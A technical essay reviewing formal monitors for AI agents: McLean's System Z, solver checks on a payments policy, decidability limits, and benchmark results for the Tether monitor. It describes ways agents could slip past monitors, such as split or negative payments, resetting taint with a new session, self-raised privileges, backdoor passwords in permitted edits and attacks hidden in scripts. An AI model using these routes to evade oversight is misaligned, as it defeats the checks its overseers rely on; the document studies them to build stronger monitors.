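A monitor that is allowed false alarms can enforce more than the theorem suggests, because it can enforce a stricter rule than its owner intended. Tether, for example, treats everything a script has read as a source of everything it writes. The two best-known limits on monitors, liveness and non-interference, are limits on exact enforcement. A monitor can enforce stricter substitutes, but these also forbid some behaviour that the original rules allow.

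### "Every payment is eventually confirmed"

Suppose an agent can make payments and send confirmations, and every payment must be confirmed at some later time. This is a liveness requirement, because an agent that has not yet confirmed a payment may still do so. Ray uses it as his example of what a monitor cannot enforce. A transparent monitor must allow the payment, because the agent may be about to confirm it. If the agent then stops, the money has gone and the monitor can do nothing.

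Monitors that can hold an action and release it later do better. They keep the payment in a queue until the agent asks to send the confirmation, and then release both. This works if the payment can wait, but it changes the task if the agent needs the bank's reply to write the confirmation.

A deadline makes the rule a safety property, but the monitor can enforce a rule only if it controls the event that would break it. If the agent must confirm within ten actions, the monitor can refuse everything except a confirmation once nine actions have passed without one. If the agent must confirm within ten minutes, refusing its other actions does not stop the clock, so it can still miss the deadline.

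Refusing all payments would also satisfy the original rule, but then the agent could never pay anyone. It is often better to reverse the order, so that the agent cannot pay until it has, for example, an approved invoice on record. A latch can enforce this order, but it can still only block actions. In the procurement experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the monitor could stop the agent from repeating a finished step but could not make it carry out a step it had skipped.

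### Non-interference

A rule that judges runs one at a time cannot express non-interference, the requirement that secret inputs make no difference to public outputs. To prove this, suppose the secret is one bit and the agent publishes one bit, so each run is a pair (secret, output).

- An agent that always publishes 0 has the runs (0, 0) and (1, 0). It reveals nothing about the secret.
- An agent that always publishes 1 has the runs (0, 1) and (1, 1). It reveals nothing either.
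- An agent that publishes the secret has the runs (0, 0) and (1, 1).

A rule that accepts both harmless agents has to accept all four of their runs, so it also accepts both runs of the third agent, which leaks the secret every time. The run (1, 1) is the same whether the agent copied the secret or would have published 1 regardless, so a monitor cannot distinguish the two cases even with a complete record of the run.

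The usual substitute is a taint flag, one bit of state that records whether the agent has read the secret. Forbidding the agent to publish anything once the flag is set is a safety property, and the flag is all the memory needed to enforce it. This rule stops the third agent. It also stops the first two if they read the secret before publishing their constant. Those false alarms occur because the rule checks only the current run, while the original question was about all possible runs.

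### System Z

An invariant constrains the values of the attributes, which are supposed to represent something in the world. A system can keep the invariant true by changing those values and still allow the harm. The standard example concerns the Bell–LaPadula model, a state machine that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed in the 1970s for computers holding classified files.

A state in their model records which users and programs currently have access to which files, a table of permissions, and the security levels of all users, programs and files. A state is secure if it meets three conditions. Nobody has read access to a file above their clearance. No untrusted program can write to a file below its current level, which prevents it from copying secrets to lower levels. Every current access appears in the table of permissions. A system is secure if all its reachable states are. Their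 Basic Security Theorem reduces this to a check of the starting state and each step. The system must start in a secure state, and each step must add no access that violates the conditions and remove any that has come to violate them.

*Reasoning About Security Models* (McLean, 1987) describes a system that satisfies all of this but protects nothing. System Z has one kind of action. When anyone requests any kind of access to a file, the system downgrades every user and every file to the lowest level, enters the permission in the table and grants the access. Suppose a clerk with no clearance asks to read a secret file. The clerk and the file are then both at the lowest level, so the clerk's clearance is sufficient. Nobody can write to a lower level because there isn't one, and the table contains the permission. The new state therefore meets all three conditions, even though the clerk can now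 read the secret file.

McLean had already criticized the theorem itself in 1985, in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*. He reversed the condition on writing, so that programs could copy secret information into unclassified files, such as "the Washington Post", and proved the corresponding theorem for the reversed model by the same induction. Since the theorem holds for nearly any definition of a secure state, proving it is no evidence that the definition is good.

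An appendix by Wu and colleagues has the same weakness. They call a state safe if every permitted step from it satisfies the axioms, and define the permitted steps as those that satisfy the axioms. Every state is then safe by definition, including one that is both outside and tainted, and the proof would work with different axioms too. The invariant T ⇒ Z = inside is more informative because it excludes that state.

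But, as with System Z, an unsafe system can satisfy that invariant. Suppose we add an action called "new session" to the catalogue, which clears the taint but keeps the agent's transcript. The agent can then read the database, start a new session, move outside and publish what it read without ever entering a state that is both outside and tainted.

The same trick works on richer models. One example invariant from Sistla and colleagues is that the agent's context taint never rises above Sensitive, so the agent never takes in anything Secret. Only reading a resource or receiving network data can raise the taint, and their policy permits either only when the data's label is Sensitive or lower. The join of two such labels is also Sensitive or lower, so the invariant is inductive. An added action that relabelled a private key as Public would not change the context taint, so the proof would still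 succeed even though the agent could now read the key.

Rules for changing labels and limits therefore need constraints too. McLean proposed restricting actions as well as states. An action that grants access must leave all security levels and permissions unchanged, and an action that changes a level must do nothing else and must not leave any current access in violation. System Z fails because it changes levels and grants access in the same action. McLean admitted that this definition was still too permissive. Somebody could lower a file's level while nobody had it open, then open it in a separate step, so the model must also restrict who may change a level, for example by giving that power to a security officer.

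The same regress appears with limits. In the payment model of Wu and colleagues, changing the limit requires a high privilege level, so an agent that could raise its own privilege would be allowed to set any limit. The model therefore needs a separate rule against raising one's own privilege. In one of their traces, GPT-5.2 tried to raise its level from 1 to 2, which this rule forbids.

For the office network, the missing constraint is T ⇒ T′, which means a tainted session stays tainted. A designer who wants only state invariants can add a second memory attribute, R, for "the database has been read in this transcript", and require R ⇒ T. "New session" then violates the invariant immediately, because it clears T and leaves R true. This approach depends on the update rule for R being right, so somebody has to check that rule against what the agent can still see. Adding more attributes doesn't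 remove the need for that check.

### The replies to McLean

System Z caused an argument on a computer security mailing list in 1986, and McLean answered several of the replies in his paper. Some readers thought that the Bell–LaPadula model contained an unstated "tranquility principle", under which the security level of a file in use never changes. He replied that the principle was not in the published model, that one of the model's example rules broke it, and that a system that always obeyed it would be too restrictive to use.

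Others thought that the definition of security included the example rules Bell and LaPadula had written for the Multics operating system, and that these rules excluded System Z. McLean replied with an analogy. The point (3, 4) is five units from the origin and its coordinates add up to 7, but not every point at that distance has coordinates that add up to 7. Likewise, the Multics rules were one way to satisfy the three conditions, and System Z was another.

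A third group asked why anybody should care, since the model was only a framework for describing systems. McLean pointed out that the US Defense Department's evaluation criteria treated it as much more than that. *The Foundations of Computer Security*, an essay that sided with him, also argued that most people defined a secure system as one that produces a sequence of secure states, and that System Z showed this definition to be inadequate.

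Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, objected that McLean had misunderstood what a model was for. He accused McLean of errors in reasoning and of confusing the logician's sense of "model" with the sense used in science and engineering, where a model is an abstraction that helps people think about a particular problem. Bell has a point about purpose, since the three conditions are still useful for finding bad states and nobody proposed to build System Z. But McLean objected to inferring "the system is secure" from "every state meets the conditions", and a different understanding of "model" does not justify that inference.

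Tranquility may suit agents better than it suited Multics, a shared system that ran for months and sometimes had to change its files' levels. An agent's session may last an hour. The session taint of Wu and colleagues and Tether's context taint are meant to be permanent, so an agent that has read something sensitive can return to an untainted state only by starting again with an empty transcript. File labels in Tether can fall when the agent overwrites or deletes a file, and the update rules for those actions most need checking.

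## Which checks a solver can decide

Each time the agent proposes an action, a monitor must check whether it would leave the system in a safe state. This check involves one action in a state whose values are already known, and a solver can often complete it in under a millisecond. The people who write the rules need to run a check only when the rules change, but they must determine whether any sequence of permitted actions can end in a bad state. That check covers sequences of every length, and for some kinds of policy no algorithm can decide it in every case.

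### Checking one payment

The payments model of Wu and colleagues is small enough to work through in full. Its state (o, ℓ, p) records the money sent, the daily limit and the privilege level, and starts at (0, 500, 1). Every state must meet two conditions:

- o ≤ ℓ
- if ℓ ≠ 500, then p ≥ 10

A transfer of amount a gives o′ = o + a and leaves ℓ unchanged. Changing the limit to v gives ℓ′ = v and leaves o unchanged. The monitor permits an action only if the resulting state meets both conditions.

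Suppose an agent wants to send 600 and splits it into three transfers of 200. The first two bring the total to 400. For the third, the part of the solver's input that matters is

o = 400, ℓ = 500, o′ = o + 200, ℓ′ = ℓ, o′ ≤ ℓ′

The first four statements give o′ = 600 and ℓ′ = 500, which contradicts the fifth. No values make all five true, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and the monitor refuses the transfer. Wu and colleagues also track each rule separately inside the solver, so it can report which rules the action conflicts with.

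### A missing equation

Now suppose the agent, still at privilege 1, asks to raise the limit to 600. The transition rules that Wu and colleagues write out for this case give the next total and the next limit but do not mention the next privilege level, p′. The solver's input is then

p = 1, o′ = 0, ℓ′ = 600, o′ ≤ ℓ′, and if ℓ′ ≠ 500 then p′ ≥ 10

Nothing connects p′ to p, so the solver can make every statement true by setting p′ to 10. A monitor that permits any satisfiable action would therefore let an unprivileged agent raise its own limit.

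Wu and colleagues derive a contradiction from the new limit and the privilege level before the action, which works only if the action leaves that level unchanged. Adding p′ = p to both transition rules makes the encoding match their argument, and the solver then finds the request unsatisfiable. This condition is easy to omit because people describing an action naturally list only what it changes.

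A differently worded query is less sensitive to this mistake. Let T(s, a, s′) mean that s′ is a possible result of action a in state s, and let Φ(s′) mean that s′ meets the safety conditions.

- **Satisfiability check:** is there an s′ for which T(s, a, s′) and Φ(s′) are both true? If so, permit the action.
- **Validity check:** is there an s′ for which T(s, a, s′) is true and Φ(s′) is false? If not, permit the action.

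A formula is valid if it is true for all values of its variables. The second check establishes that "T implies Φ" is valid, by showing that its negation is unsatisfiable, so the same solver can run both checks. They can give different answers to a request to set the limit to 600:

| Formula for the action | Privilege | Satisfiability check | Validity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| says nothing about p′ | 1 | permits | refuses |
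| says nothing about p′ | 10 | permits | refuses |
| includes p′ = p | 1 | refuses | refuses |
| includes p′ = p | 10 | permits | permits |
| contradicts itself | any | refuses | permits |

With the equation missing, the validity check rejects both the unprivileged agent and an administrator at privilege 10, because p′ = 1 is a possible result and breaks the second condition. The administrator would probably complain, and somebody would find the missing equation. Under the satisfiability check, nobody with a legitimate request would notice the error.

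The last row shows a weakness of the validity check. If a typo makes the formula say that the new limit is both 500 and 600, the action has no possible result, and therefore no bad result, so the check permits it. To prevent this, a monitor can confirm that at least one result exists as well as that no result is bad. When every formula gives each attribute exactly one next value, the two checks always agree.

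### What the rules leave unsaid

The argument that splitting a payment cannot get around the limit relies on the total never falling, but the transition rules do not require amounts to be non-negative. Transfers of 400, −300 and 400 bring the total to 400, then 100, then 500. Every state is within the limit, so both checks permit all three transfers. The total is accurate if the payment service returns 300 to the account, but if the service rejects the negative transfer after the monitor has counted it, 800 has left the account while the monitor shows 500.

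The proof by induction still holds, because o ≤ ℓ is true throughout. But o no longer measures the money sent, and the solver cannot detect this because no formula specifies what o should measure. Requiring a ≥ 0 in the payload's schema or in the formula fixes the problem.

The condition on the limit also has an odd consequence. It requires privilege 10 in every state where the limit differs from 500, not just at the moment when somebody changes it. If an administrator raises the limit to 600 for an ordinary agent, the agent cannot use it, because a state with limit 600 and privilege 1 is unsafe by definition. A rule about the step fits the intention better:

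if ℓ′ ≠ ℓ, then p ≥ 10

This follows McLean's advice to restrict actions as well as states. It also needs no equation for p′, because it refers only to the privilege level before the action.

### Results for the payments case

Wu and colleagues tested the payments case with six language models as agents. In some runs the agent tried to split a payment or change the limit, and the other runs were harmless. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no valid runs. For the other five models, they report that their monitor was 100% accurate, with no false alarms. They compared it with stateless rules, which are applied to each request separately, and with a language model acting as judge.

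| Agent's model | Stateless rules | Model as judge | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 50.0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 53.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini Flash | 98.3% | 75.0% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.0% | 43.3% | 100% |

"Accuracy" here appears to mean the share of attack runs that the monitor blocked, since only that reading fits the other reported scores. The numbers are consistent with 60 attack runs and 30 harmless runs per model. The judge raised the only false alarms, blocking 6.7% of the harmless GPT-5.4 runs.

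The algebra predicts the solver's perfect score, because the rules were written to stop both kinds of attack. The score is some evidence that the implementation works, but very little evidence about attacks that nobody anticipated. Wu and colleagues describe the experiments as illustrations of the mechanism, not as a representative benchmark.

The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of the solver from the benefit of keeping a running total. Stateless rules cannot detect a split payment because they don't store the earlier parts. A few lines of ordinary code that added up the transfers would have stopped the third one too. A solver is more useful when many rules interact or when an action has several possible results.

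The solver took 0.44 milliseconds per decision on average, compared with about 15 seconds for the judge and 0.001 milliseconds for the stateless rules. The solver and judge times are not directly comparable, because the solver's covers only solving, while the judge's includes generating its whole written answer. Limiting the judge to a one-word verdict would narrow the roughly 35,000-fold gap, but probably not close it.

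### Asking about every run at once

A monitor that checks each step guarantees only the conditions it checks. Owners often care about a consequence that no single rule states, and want to know before the agent starts whether the rules together imply it. A solver can help answer this if variables replace the known numbers.

Suppose the designer drops the check on the next state and puts a guard on each action instead. A transfer requires a ≥ 0 and o + a ≤ ℓ, and a change of limit requires p ≥ 10. Do these guards keep the total within the limit? For transfers, the solver looks for values that satisfy

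o ≤ ℓ, a ≥ 0, o + a ≤ ℓ, o′ = o + a, ℓ′ = ℓ, o′ > ℓ′

There are none, so no permitted transfer of any size can take the total from within the limit to above it. For changes of limit, it looks for values that satisfy

o ≤ ℓ, p ≥ 10, o′ = o, ℓ′ = v, o′ > ℓ′

This time the solver finds counterexamples, such as o = 400, ℓ = 500, p = 10 and v = 300. If an administrator lowers the limit to 300 after the agent has sent 400, the total exceeds the limit. The designer can forbid such changes, or check only the weaker property that no transfer exceeds the limit in force at the time.

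The solver may have found a state that no run reaches, as in the office-supplies example. If every session starts at privilege 1 and no action can raise the privilege, adding "p = 1" to the condition makes the condition inductive and removes the counterexample. A satisfiable answer can therefore mean either that the policy has a fault or that the proposed invariant is too weak.

### Tether's theorem

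Sistla and colleagues use this kind of induction on a much larger policy. The one in their experiments has 24 rules in four modules, plus lists of exempt paths and approved hosts. In Lean, they proved seven invariants for every sequence of permitted abstract actions, however long:

| Invariant | What holds on every permitted run |
|---|---|
| No secret access | If the agent starts without secret data, none enters its context |
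| No tainted escalation | An agent that has seen sensitive, secret or untrusted data cannot gain privileges |
| System integrity | No action changes a protected system path, apart from listed exemptions |
| No tainted protected edits | An agent that has seen such data cannot change protected paths, except caches |
| No exfiltration | Secret data reaches only local hosts, and sensitive data only those and the application's own services |
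| Host blocklist | No data goes to a blocked host |
| Host allowlist | If the task has an allowlist, the agent contacts only local hosts, the application's services and the hosts declared for the task |

The blocklist invariant is close to a restatement of the rules. The exfiltration invariant takes more work, because data can pass through many files before it leaves. Suppose the agent copies a private key to a temporary file and then tries to upload that file. The condition "no secret has left so far" is not inductive, because it holds in a state where the temporary file contains the key but is labelled Public, and a permitted upload in that state would leak the key.

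A stronger condition excludes that state by requiring every file's label to be at least as high as the starting label of any data that has flowed into it. Copying preserves this condition because the destination's label becomes at least as high as the source's. Reading a file adds its label to the agent's context taint, and writing passes the taint on to the file. Since the policy blocks sending anything above Internal to an outside host, the key cannot leave, however many temporary files it passes through.

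The theorem also defines data flow independently of the labels. Its secrecy invariant requires that data labelled Secret *at the start* never reaches the agent's context. An added action that relabelled the key as Public and then let the agent read it would break the proof, but the simpler condition on the context taint, discussed earlier with System Z, would still hold.

Sistla and colleagues also proved that, in any policy written in their policy language, adding a permissive rule never overrides a refusal by an existing rule, and changing the order of the rules makes no difference. These results matter when different people maintain different modules.

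### How the proofs are found

To check an invariant, the designer defines the bad states and the starting states to consider. A language model then writes either a Lean proof or a sequence of actions that leads to a bad state, and Lean checks the result. Lean rejects any proof with a gap, so the language model's mistakes can waste time but cannot cause an unsafe policy to be certified. The monitor runs the same Lean definitions that the proofs are about, so nobody has to translate the policy into another language.

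This also made it easier to revise the policy. Sistla and colleagues had a language model propose changes, replayed recorded runs to find rules to improve, and then checked the invariants again. Without the last check, a change that removed false alarms could also have opened a leak.

The method is not a decision procedure, an algorithm that always stops with a correct yes or no. The language model searches within a budget and may find neither a proof nor a counterexample. In that case, it may have missed an invariant that makes the policy safe or a long sequence that makes it unsafe. Sistla and colleagues note that a solver or a graph search could replace the language model, but whether such a tool always reaches an answer depends on what the policy can express.

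### Where the boundary lies

A problem is decidable if a decision procedure exists for it. Small changes to what a model can store or compare can make a decidable problem undecidable, or the reverse.

| What the check covers | Decidable? |
|---|---|
| One formula in linear arithmetic | yes |
| Every run of one finite state machine | yes |
| Every run, with totals that only grow and rules that compare them with constants | yes |
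| Every run, with two counters that can rise, fall and be tested for zero | no |
| Every run, with access rules that can create new users and files | no |
| Every run of an arbitrary agent program | no |
| Runs of at most H steps, with finitely many possibilities at each step | yes |
| All finite systems at once | no |

Linear arithmetic allows addition, comparison and multiplication by constants, and Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that it is decidable for whole numbers. A 2% fee is linear because the percentage is fixed. Converting a payment at an unknown exchange rate multiplies two unknowns, and no algorithm can decide every question about whole numbers that involves such products. This limit affects only checks on the whole policy, because the monitor has both the amount and the rate at run time.

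A program can explore a finite state machine by following every permitted step from the start until it finds no new states. This search always ends, but it can take years when there are many attributes.

### Counters that rise and counters that fall

A solver that can check any single step can't necessarily check all runs. Ray shows this with a basic test for any set of rules, which is whether the policy can ever refuse anything. A policy can refuse something exactly when its bad state is reachable.

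Suppose a policy has two counters and can add 1 to either, subtract 1 from either, and test whether either is zero. A program with only these instructions can imitate any other program. Ray turns such a program into a policy whose memory holds the two counters and the current line of the program. Each time the agent takes an action called "tick", the policy carries out one line. The line that halts the program is the bad state, so an agent that keeps ticking reaches the bad state if and only if the program halts. No algorithm can decide in general whether a program halts, so none can decide in general whether such a policy can reach the bad state.

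A monitor can still enforce this policy easily. At each tick it computes the next line and blocks the tick if that line is the halting one. This doesn't require deciding whether the program will ever reach the halting line.

Ray also identifies a useful class of policies that can be analysed, in which counters never decrease and rules compare them with constants, not with each other. If the limit is fixed at 500, totals of 501 and 9,000 have the same consequences, because neither can come down again. The analysis can therefore record every total above 500 as 501, which leaves 502 possible values without changing the result.

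A separate cap for each recipient is no harder to check, even if the number of recipients is unlimited. Each recipient's total changes independently, so if a run can break one recipient's cap, a run with only that recipient can break it too. Checking one recipient is therefore enough. Ray proves that the problem for the whole class is in PSPACE, meaning that an algorithm can solve it using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the policy, though the time may still grow exponentially.

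Negative amounts would invalidate the shortcut. Subtracting 400 takes 501 to 101, which is within the limit, but takes 9,000 to 8,600, which is still over it. Comparing counters with each other has a similar effect. If one counter records deposits and another records withdrawals, their difference can fall even though neither counter ever does, and testing whether the counters are equal tests whether the difference is zero. Two such pairs can replace the two counters in Ray's construction.

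The payments model compares the total with a limit that can change, so it falls outside Ray's class unless the limit is fixed. It can still be analysed, and the queries above needed only a few lines each. Undecidability means that no single algorithm works for every policy of a certain kind, though many of those policies may still be easy to analyse individually.

### Access rights and new users

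The classic result of this sort is about operating systems. In 1976 Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman studied a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might access, and a list of rights in each cell. A command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or removes rights, rows or columns. Their safety question was whether a given right could ever appear in a cell that had lacked it.

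"Protection in Operating Systems" (1976) models permissions as a table that commands can change, and asks whether any sequence of commands could give someone a particular permission they didn't have. The paper proves that no algorithm can answer this for every set of commands, because the table can simulate a computer's memory and grow without limit as commands create new rows. The question is decidable if the commands can't create anything, since the table then has finitely many possible contents. It is also decidable if each command makes only one elementary change.

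An agent that can start other agents and give them credentials has creation commands. A designer could fix the number and roles of its sub-agents so that the system can be analysed automatically, or prove properties of its particular rules by hand.

### Arbitrary agents and fixed horizons

Verifying the agent itself, without a monitor, is even harder. Nayebi (2025) proves in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever do something catastrophic. For any program, one can build an agent that stays idle while the program runs and does something catastrophic if the program halts. An algorithm that could always determine whether such an agent is safe could also determine whether any program halts, which no algorithm can do. A proof about a monitor avoids this problem because it covers every action an agent could propose.

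Nayebi suggests looking only a fixed number of steps ahead. If each step has b possibilities, there are at most bᴴ runs of H steps, so a program can in principle check them all. Ten possibilities per step over 20 steps already give 10²⁰ runs.

Nayebi also states a much stronger result, that a fast randomised algorithm can decide whether the probability of a violation within the horizon is exactly zero. This is hard to believe as stated. Suppose an agent guesses the solution to a logic puzzle by tossing coins and does harm only if the guess is right. The probability of harm is then zero exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast test for zero risk would therefore quickly decide whether such puzzles can be solved, which most complexity theorists believe is impossible, even with randomness. Sampling can show only that harm is rare. If 3,000 independent runs produce no violation, the probability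 of a violation in any one run is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence.

A fixed horizon also leaves all later steps unchecked. In the payments case with no rule on the running total, two transfers of 200 are within the limit, so a two-step check would find no violation.

### One finite system and all finite systems

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) explains why the finiteness of real computers only partly helps make these problems decidable. Exhaustive search can settle the question for one fixed finite system, though perhaps not in any reasonable time, but no algorithm can settle it for all finite systems at once, by a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

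The reason is again the halting problem. A logical formula can describe a record of a program's run, from its first step to the point where it halts. Some finite system fits this description if and only if the program halts. A search through larger and larger systems will eventually find one that fits if it exists, but otherwise it will never end.

For an agent's policy, this is the difference between checking a computer with three files and checking computers with any number of files. Tether's theorem covers any number. The language model found an inductive argument for one policy, and Lean checked it. This doesn't conflict with Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which rules out a method that always finds such an argument when the claim is true, but doesn't rule out finding one in a given case.

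Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an algorithm can certify the continued safety of a self-rewriting system only if the system's behaviour eventually stops changing. The theorem behind this shows that no algorithm can tell, for every possible system, whether the next rewrite will preserve safety. But the theorem doesn't rule out certifying an individual system whose behaviour keeps changing. For example, a program that alternates for ever between two behaviours, both already proved safe, is easy to certify.

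The argument is also about the agent's own behaviour. A proof about a monitor that the agent cannot alter remains valid after the agent rewrites itself, as long as the agent's actions still go through the monitor.

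## What the finite model cannot see or tell apart

A proof about every run of a finite model covers only what the model represents. An engineer who reduces an agent's situation to a few attributes can lose something important in several ways, with different effects:

| What is lost | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A safe and an unsafe situation share an abstract state, and the model assumes the worse | a text search opens a secret file but prints nothing from it | false alarm |
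| They share an abstract state, and the model assumes the better | a report labelled Public contains secret data | missed harm |
| An effect has no attribute or abstract action | an agent sends ten thousand requests to an approved site | missed harm |
| No rule covers the effect | an agent deletes the user's project | missed harm |

A monitor cannot treat two situations differently if they share an abstract state, as with the session taint in the inventory example. If a command does harm in only one of them, the monitor must either block it in both, raising a false alarm in the harmless case, or allow it in both and miss the harm.

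The check covers only effects that the model represents with an attribute or an abstract action. In Tether, sending data to a server leaves the abstract state unchanged, so the state after ten thousand requests is the same as the state after one. A rule cannot limit the number of requests unless someone adds a counter, which Sistla and colleagues mention as a possible extension.

Tether has an abstract action for deleting a file, but the policy in its experiments restricts deletion only on a list of protected paths. An agent could therefore delete a user's whole project without breaking a rule, unless somebody had put the project folder on the list. Owners complain about false alarms but rarely notice a missing rule, so a policy that changes only in response to complaints tends to get looser.

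### Tether on recorded runs

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest has 88 system-administration tasks and four harmful side tasks. LinuxArena has more than 340 software-engineering tasks in ten simulated production environments, and 81 harmful side tasks. The agent worked only on its main task in benign runs and also pursued a side task in adversarial ones. For each replay, the researchers rebuilt the task's environment in the sandbox and passed the recorded commands through the monitor one step at a time. Since the commands were fixed in advance, an agent could not react to a refusal by trying something else.

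The same 24-rule policy covered every task. Only the starting labels and the lists of permitted paths and hosts varied. Sistla and colleagues took these from the main task's description, without using the side task.

They kept only in-scope runs, in which every action ran in the foreground, could be traced and had a counterpart in Tether's model. They left out runs that needed outside services they could not imitate or that they could not replay to the end. For comparison, they gave the same runs to Auto Mode, the language-model monitor in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 5. They tried it with its default rules and then with Tether's policy and task-specific lists added to its instructions.

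| Benchmark | Monitor | Attacks blocked | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| | Auto Mode, default | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| | Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| | Auto Mode, default | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
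| | Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

Tether blocked all 344 adversarial runs and raised false alarms on 74 of the 1,590 benign ones, or 4.7%. The adversarial runs are not independent samples, because 199 of them share four side tasks, so the result is better evidence about those particular attacks than about attacks in general. If the runs were independent, no misses in 344 would put the true miss rate below about 0.9%, with 95% confidence. Sistla and colleagues also revised the policy by replaying benchmark runs, and they do not describe holding any runs back for the final test, so the policy may fit these benchmarks better than new tasks.

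### The false alarms

In 50 of the 74 false alarms, the agent edited a protected system file, such as the list of user accounts, without an instruction to do so in the main task. Some of these edits were part of installing a package. In another seven, the agent contacted a host that was not declared in the task. Sistla and colleagues consider these 57 refusals correct and suggest that the monitor could ask the user instead of refusing.

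That is reasonable for a host nobody mentioned, but less so for a package installer. Someone who asks for a program to be installed probably expects the installer to add any accounts the program needs. The rule blocks the installer's edit because an attacker who adds an account changes the same file. Tether can record which program made a change and which program started it, so a designer could exempt trusted installers. The designer would then have to be sure that an attacker could not use an exempted installer to add an account.

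The other 17 false alarms occurred when commands such as recursive text searches opened sensitive or secret files, because Tether treats these commands as reading everything they open. Sistla and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of monitoring by system calls.

Because real attacks are rare, most of the runs that a monitor blocks will be harmless, even at a false-alarm rate of 4.7%. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, 100,000 runs would contain 100 attacks and produce about 4,650 false alarms. Only about one blocked run in 48 would be an attack, even though the monitor caught all 100 attacks.

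### The comparison with a language model

Across both benchmarks, Auto Mode caught 91.6% of the attacks with its default rules and raised false alarms on 9.7% of benign runs. Many of the false alarms came from blocking file edits that the task explicitly allowed. With Tether's policy in its instructions, its false alarm rate fell to 3.5%, lower than Tether's, but it caught only 89.2% of the attacks. According to Sistla and colleagues, it applied the list of permitted hosts inconsistently, sometimes allowing requests to hosts that were not on it. In both configurations, it missed attacks hidden inside scripts, whose effects do not appear on the command line. It could also reach different verdicts on the same run.

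Most of Tether's advantage in catching attacks comes from MonitoringBenchHonest. On LinuxArena, Auto Mode with the policy missed only two of 145 attacks and raised a third as many false alarms as Tether. The test also favours Tether because it includes only runs whose actions Tether can model. A language model is most likely to beat a formal monitor on attacks that depend on the meaning of text or code, and Sistla and colleagues treat those attacks as out of scope.

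### The runs outside the test

According to Sistla and colleagues, 28.2% of the runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% of those on LinuxArena can be judged only by understanding their content, which no formal monitor can do. A further 36.3% of the runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5% of those on LinuxArena used background processes or databases. Tether can detect when an agent starts a background process or connects to a database, but it does not model what happens inside them. Sistla and colleagues therefore added rules that block background jobs, connections to database servers and changes to database files.

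They give these shares without the underlying counts, and the base is unclear. They start the analysis from the runs left over after the main test, but then describe the 28.2% and 22.1% as shares of each benchmark's runs. The other two figures may have the same base, or they may be shares of only the runs that do not depend on content, in which case they would be 26.1% and 55.7% of the original base.

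This affects how significant the perfect score on in-scope attacks is. If the base is every replayable attack, a monitor of this kind could catch at most 71.8% of the attacks on MonitoringBenchHonest and 77.9% on LinuxArena, even with perfect tracing. If the base is only the runs outside the main test, the maximum is higher, but it can't be calculated without the counts.

Blocking databases and background processes is also much cruder than modelling them. LinuxArena's applications are made up of several services, and an engineer maintaining one often has good reason to query its database. Sistla and colleagues do not report how many benign runs the stricter rules would stop. They suggest tracing the whole container, so that the monitor can follow background processes, and giving each database query its own abstract action. With labels on individual tables, for example, the monitor could allow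 a query about stock levels and block one about customers' addresses.

### A harmful edit to a permitted file

Finer labels do not help with an attack that is harmful only because of what the agent writes. Suppose an agent has permission to edit a web application's login code, and its task is to fix a bug that lets people in with an empty password. One version of the edit only fixes the bug, while another also makes the code accept a hidden password that an attacker knows.

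In both cases the agent reads the file, changes it and runs the tests. Each time, the tracer records a write to the same path, the file ends up with the same label, and nothing leaves the computer, so the monitor must give both edits the same verdict. Tether's proofs remain valid if the monitor allows both, because neither edit moves secret data, raises a privilege or touches a protected path. The harm comes later, when somebody deploys the application and the attacker logs in from another computer.

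Protecting the file would stop the harmful edit, but it would also stop the fix. A rule could instead block edits once the agent has read untrusted web pages. This would stop some attacks that begin with instructions planted on a web page, but not an agent that adds the hidden password of its own accord. It would also block an honest agent that had looked up documentation. An attribute for "all tests pass" distinguishes the two versions only if one of the tests tries the hidden password.

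An attribute for "a reviewer has approved this version" separates code with a hidden password from code without one, if the reviewer notices the password. The finite model can then guarantee that the agent never deploys an unapproved version. But the reviewer judges whether the code is harmful, and the model contains only the reviewer's answer.

Ray demonstrates the same problem with tool calls. He built 123 pairs of byte-identical calls. In each pair, one call followed an instruction from the user, and the other followed an instruction in untrusted tool output. Only the user's instruction gave the agent authority to act. A monitor that sees only the call can do no better than chance at telling the two apart.

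He then gave three small language models the surrounding messages as well and had them score how likely each call was to break a policy. A model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised call the higher score in 116 pairs and scored the two calls equally in six. One with 3 billion gave the unauthorised call the higher score in only 15 pairs and tied in the other 108, and one with half a billion tied in every pair. The conversation therefore contained the information needed to tell the two calls apart, but only the largest model used it reliably.

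### Attributes that a classifier sets

A designer can use a classifier to supply such a fact and store its output as an attribute. Sistla and colleagues suggest this for attacks that depend on content, and note that the guarantees would then hold only if the classifier is correct.

One of Ray's rules is that an assistant must never email personal data to anyone not on an approved list. To enforce it, a classifier scores each email for personal data and flags those at or above a threshold. Suppose five emails with personal data score 30, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and five without it score 10, 20, 40, 50 and 65. A threshold of 60 misses one of the first five and wrongly flags one of the others. Lowering the threshold to 30 catches all five but wrongly flags three.

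For each permitted miss rate β, Ray writes the lowest achievable rate of false blocks as roc(β). This curve can only fall or stay level as β rises. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, implies that no rule or combination of classifiers using the same information can do better. The designer can choose a point on the curve, but needs better information, such as the conversation that led to the email, to get below it.

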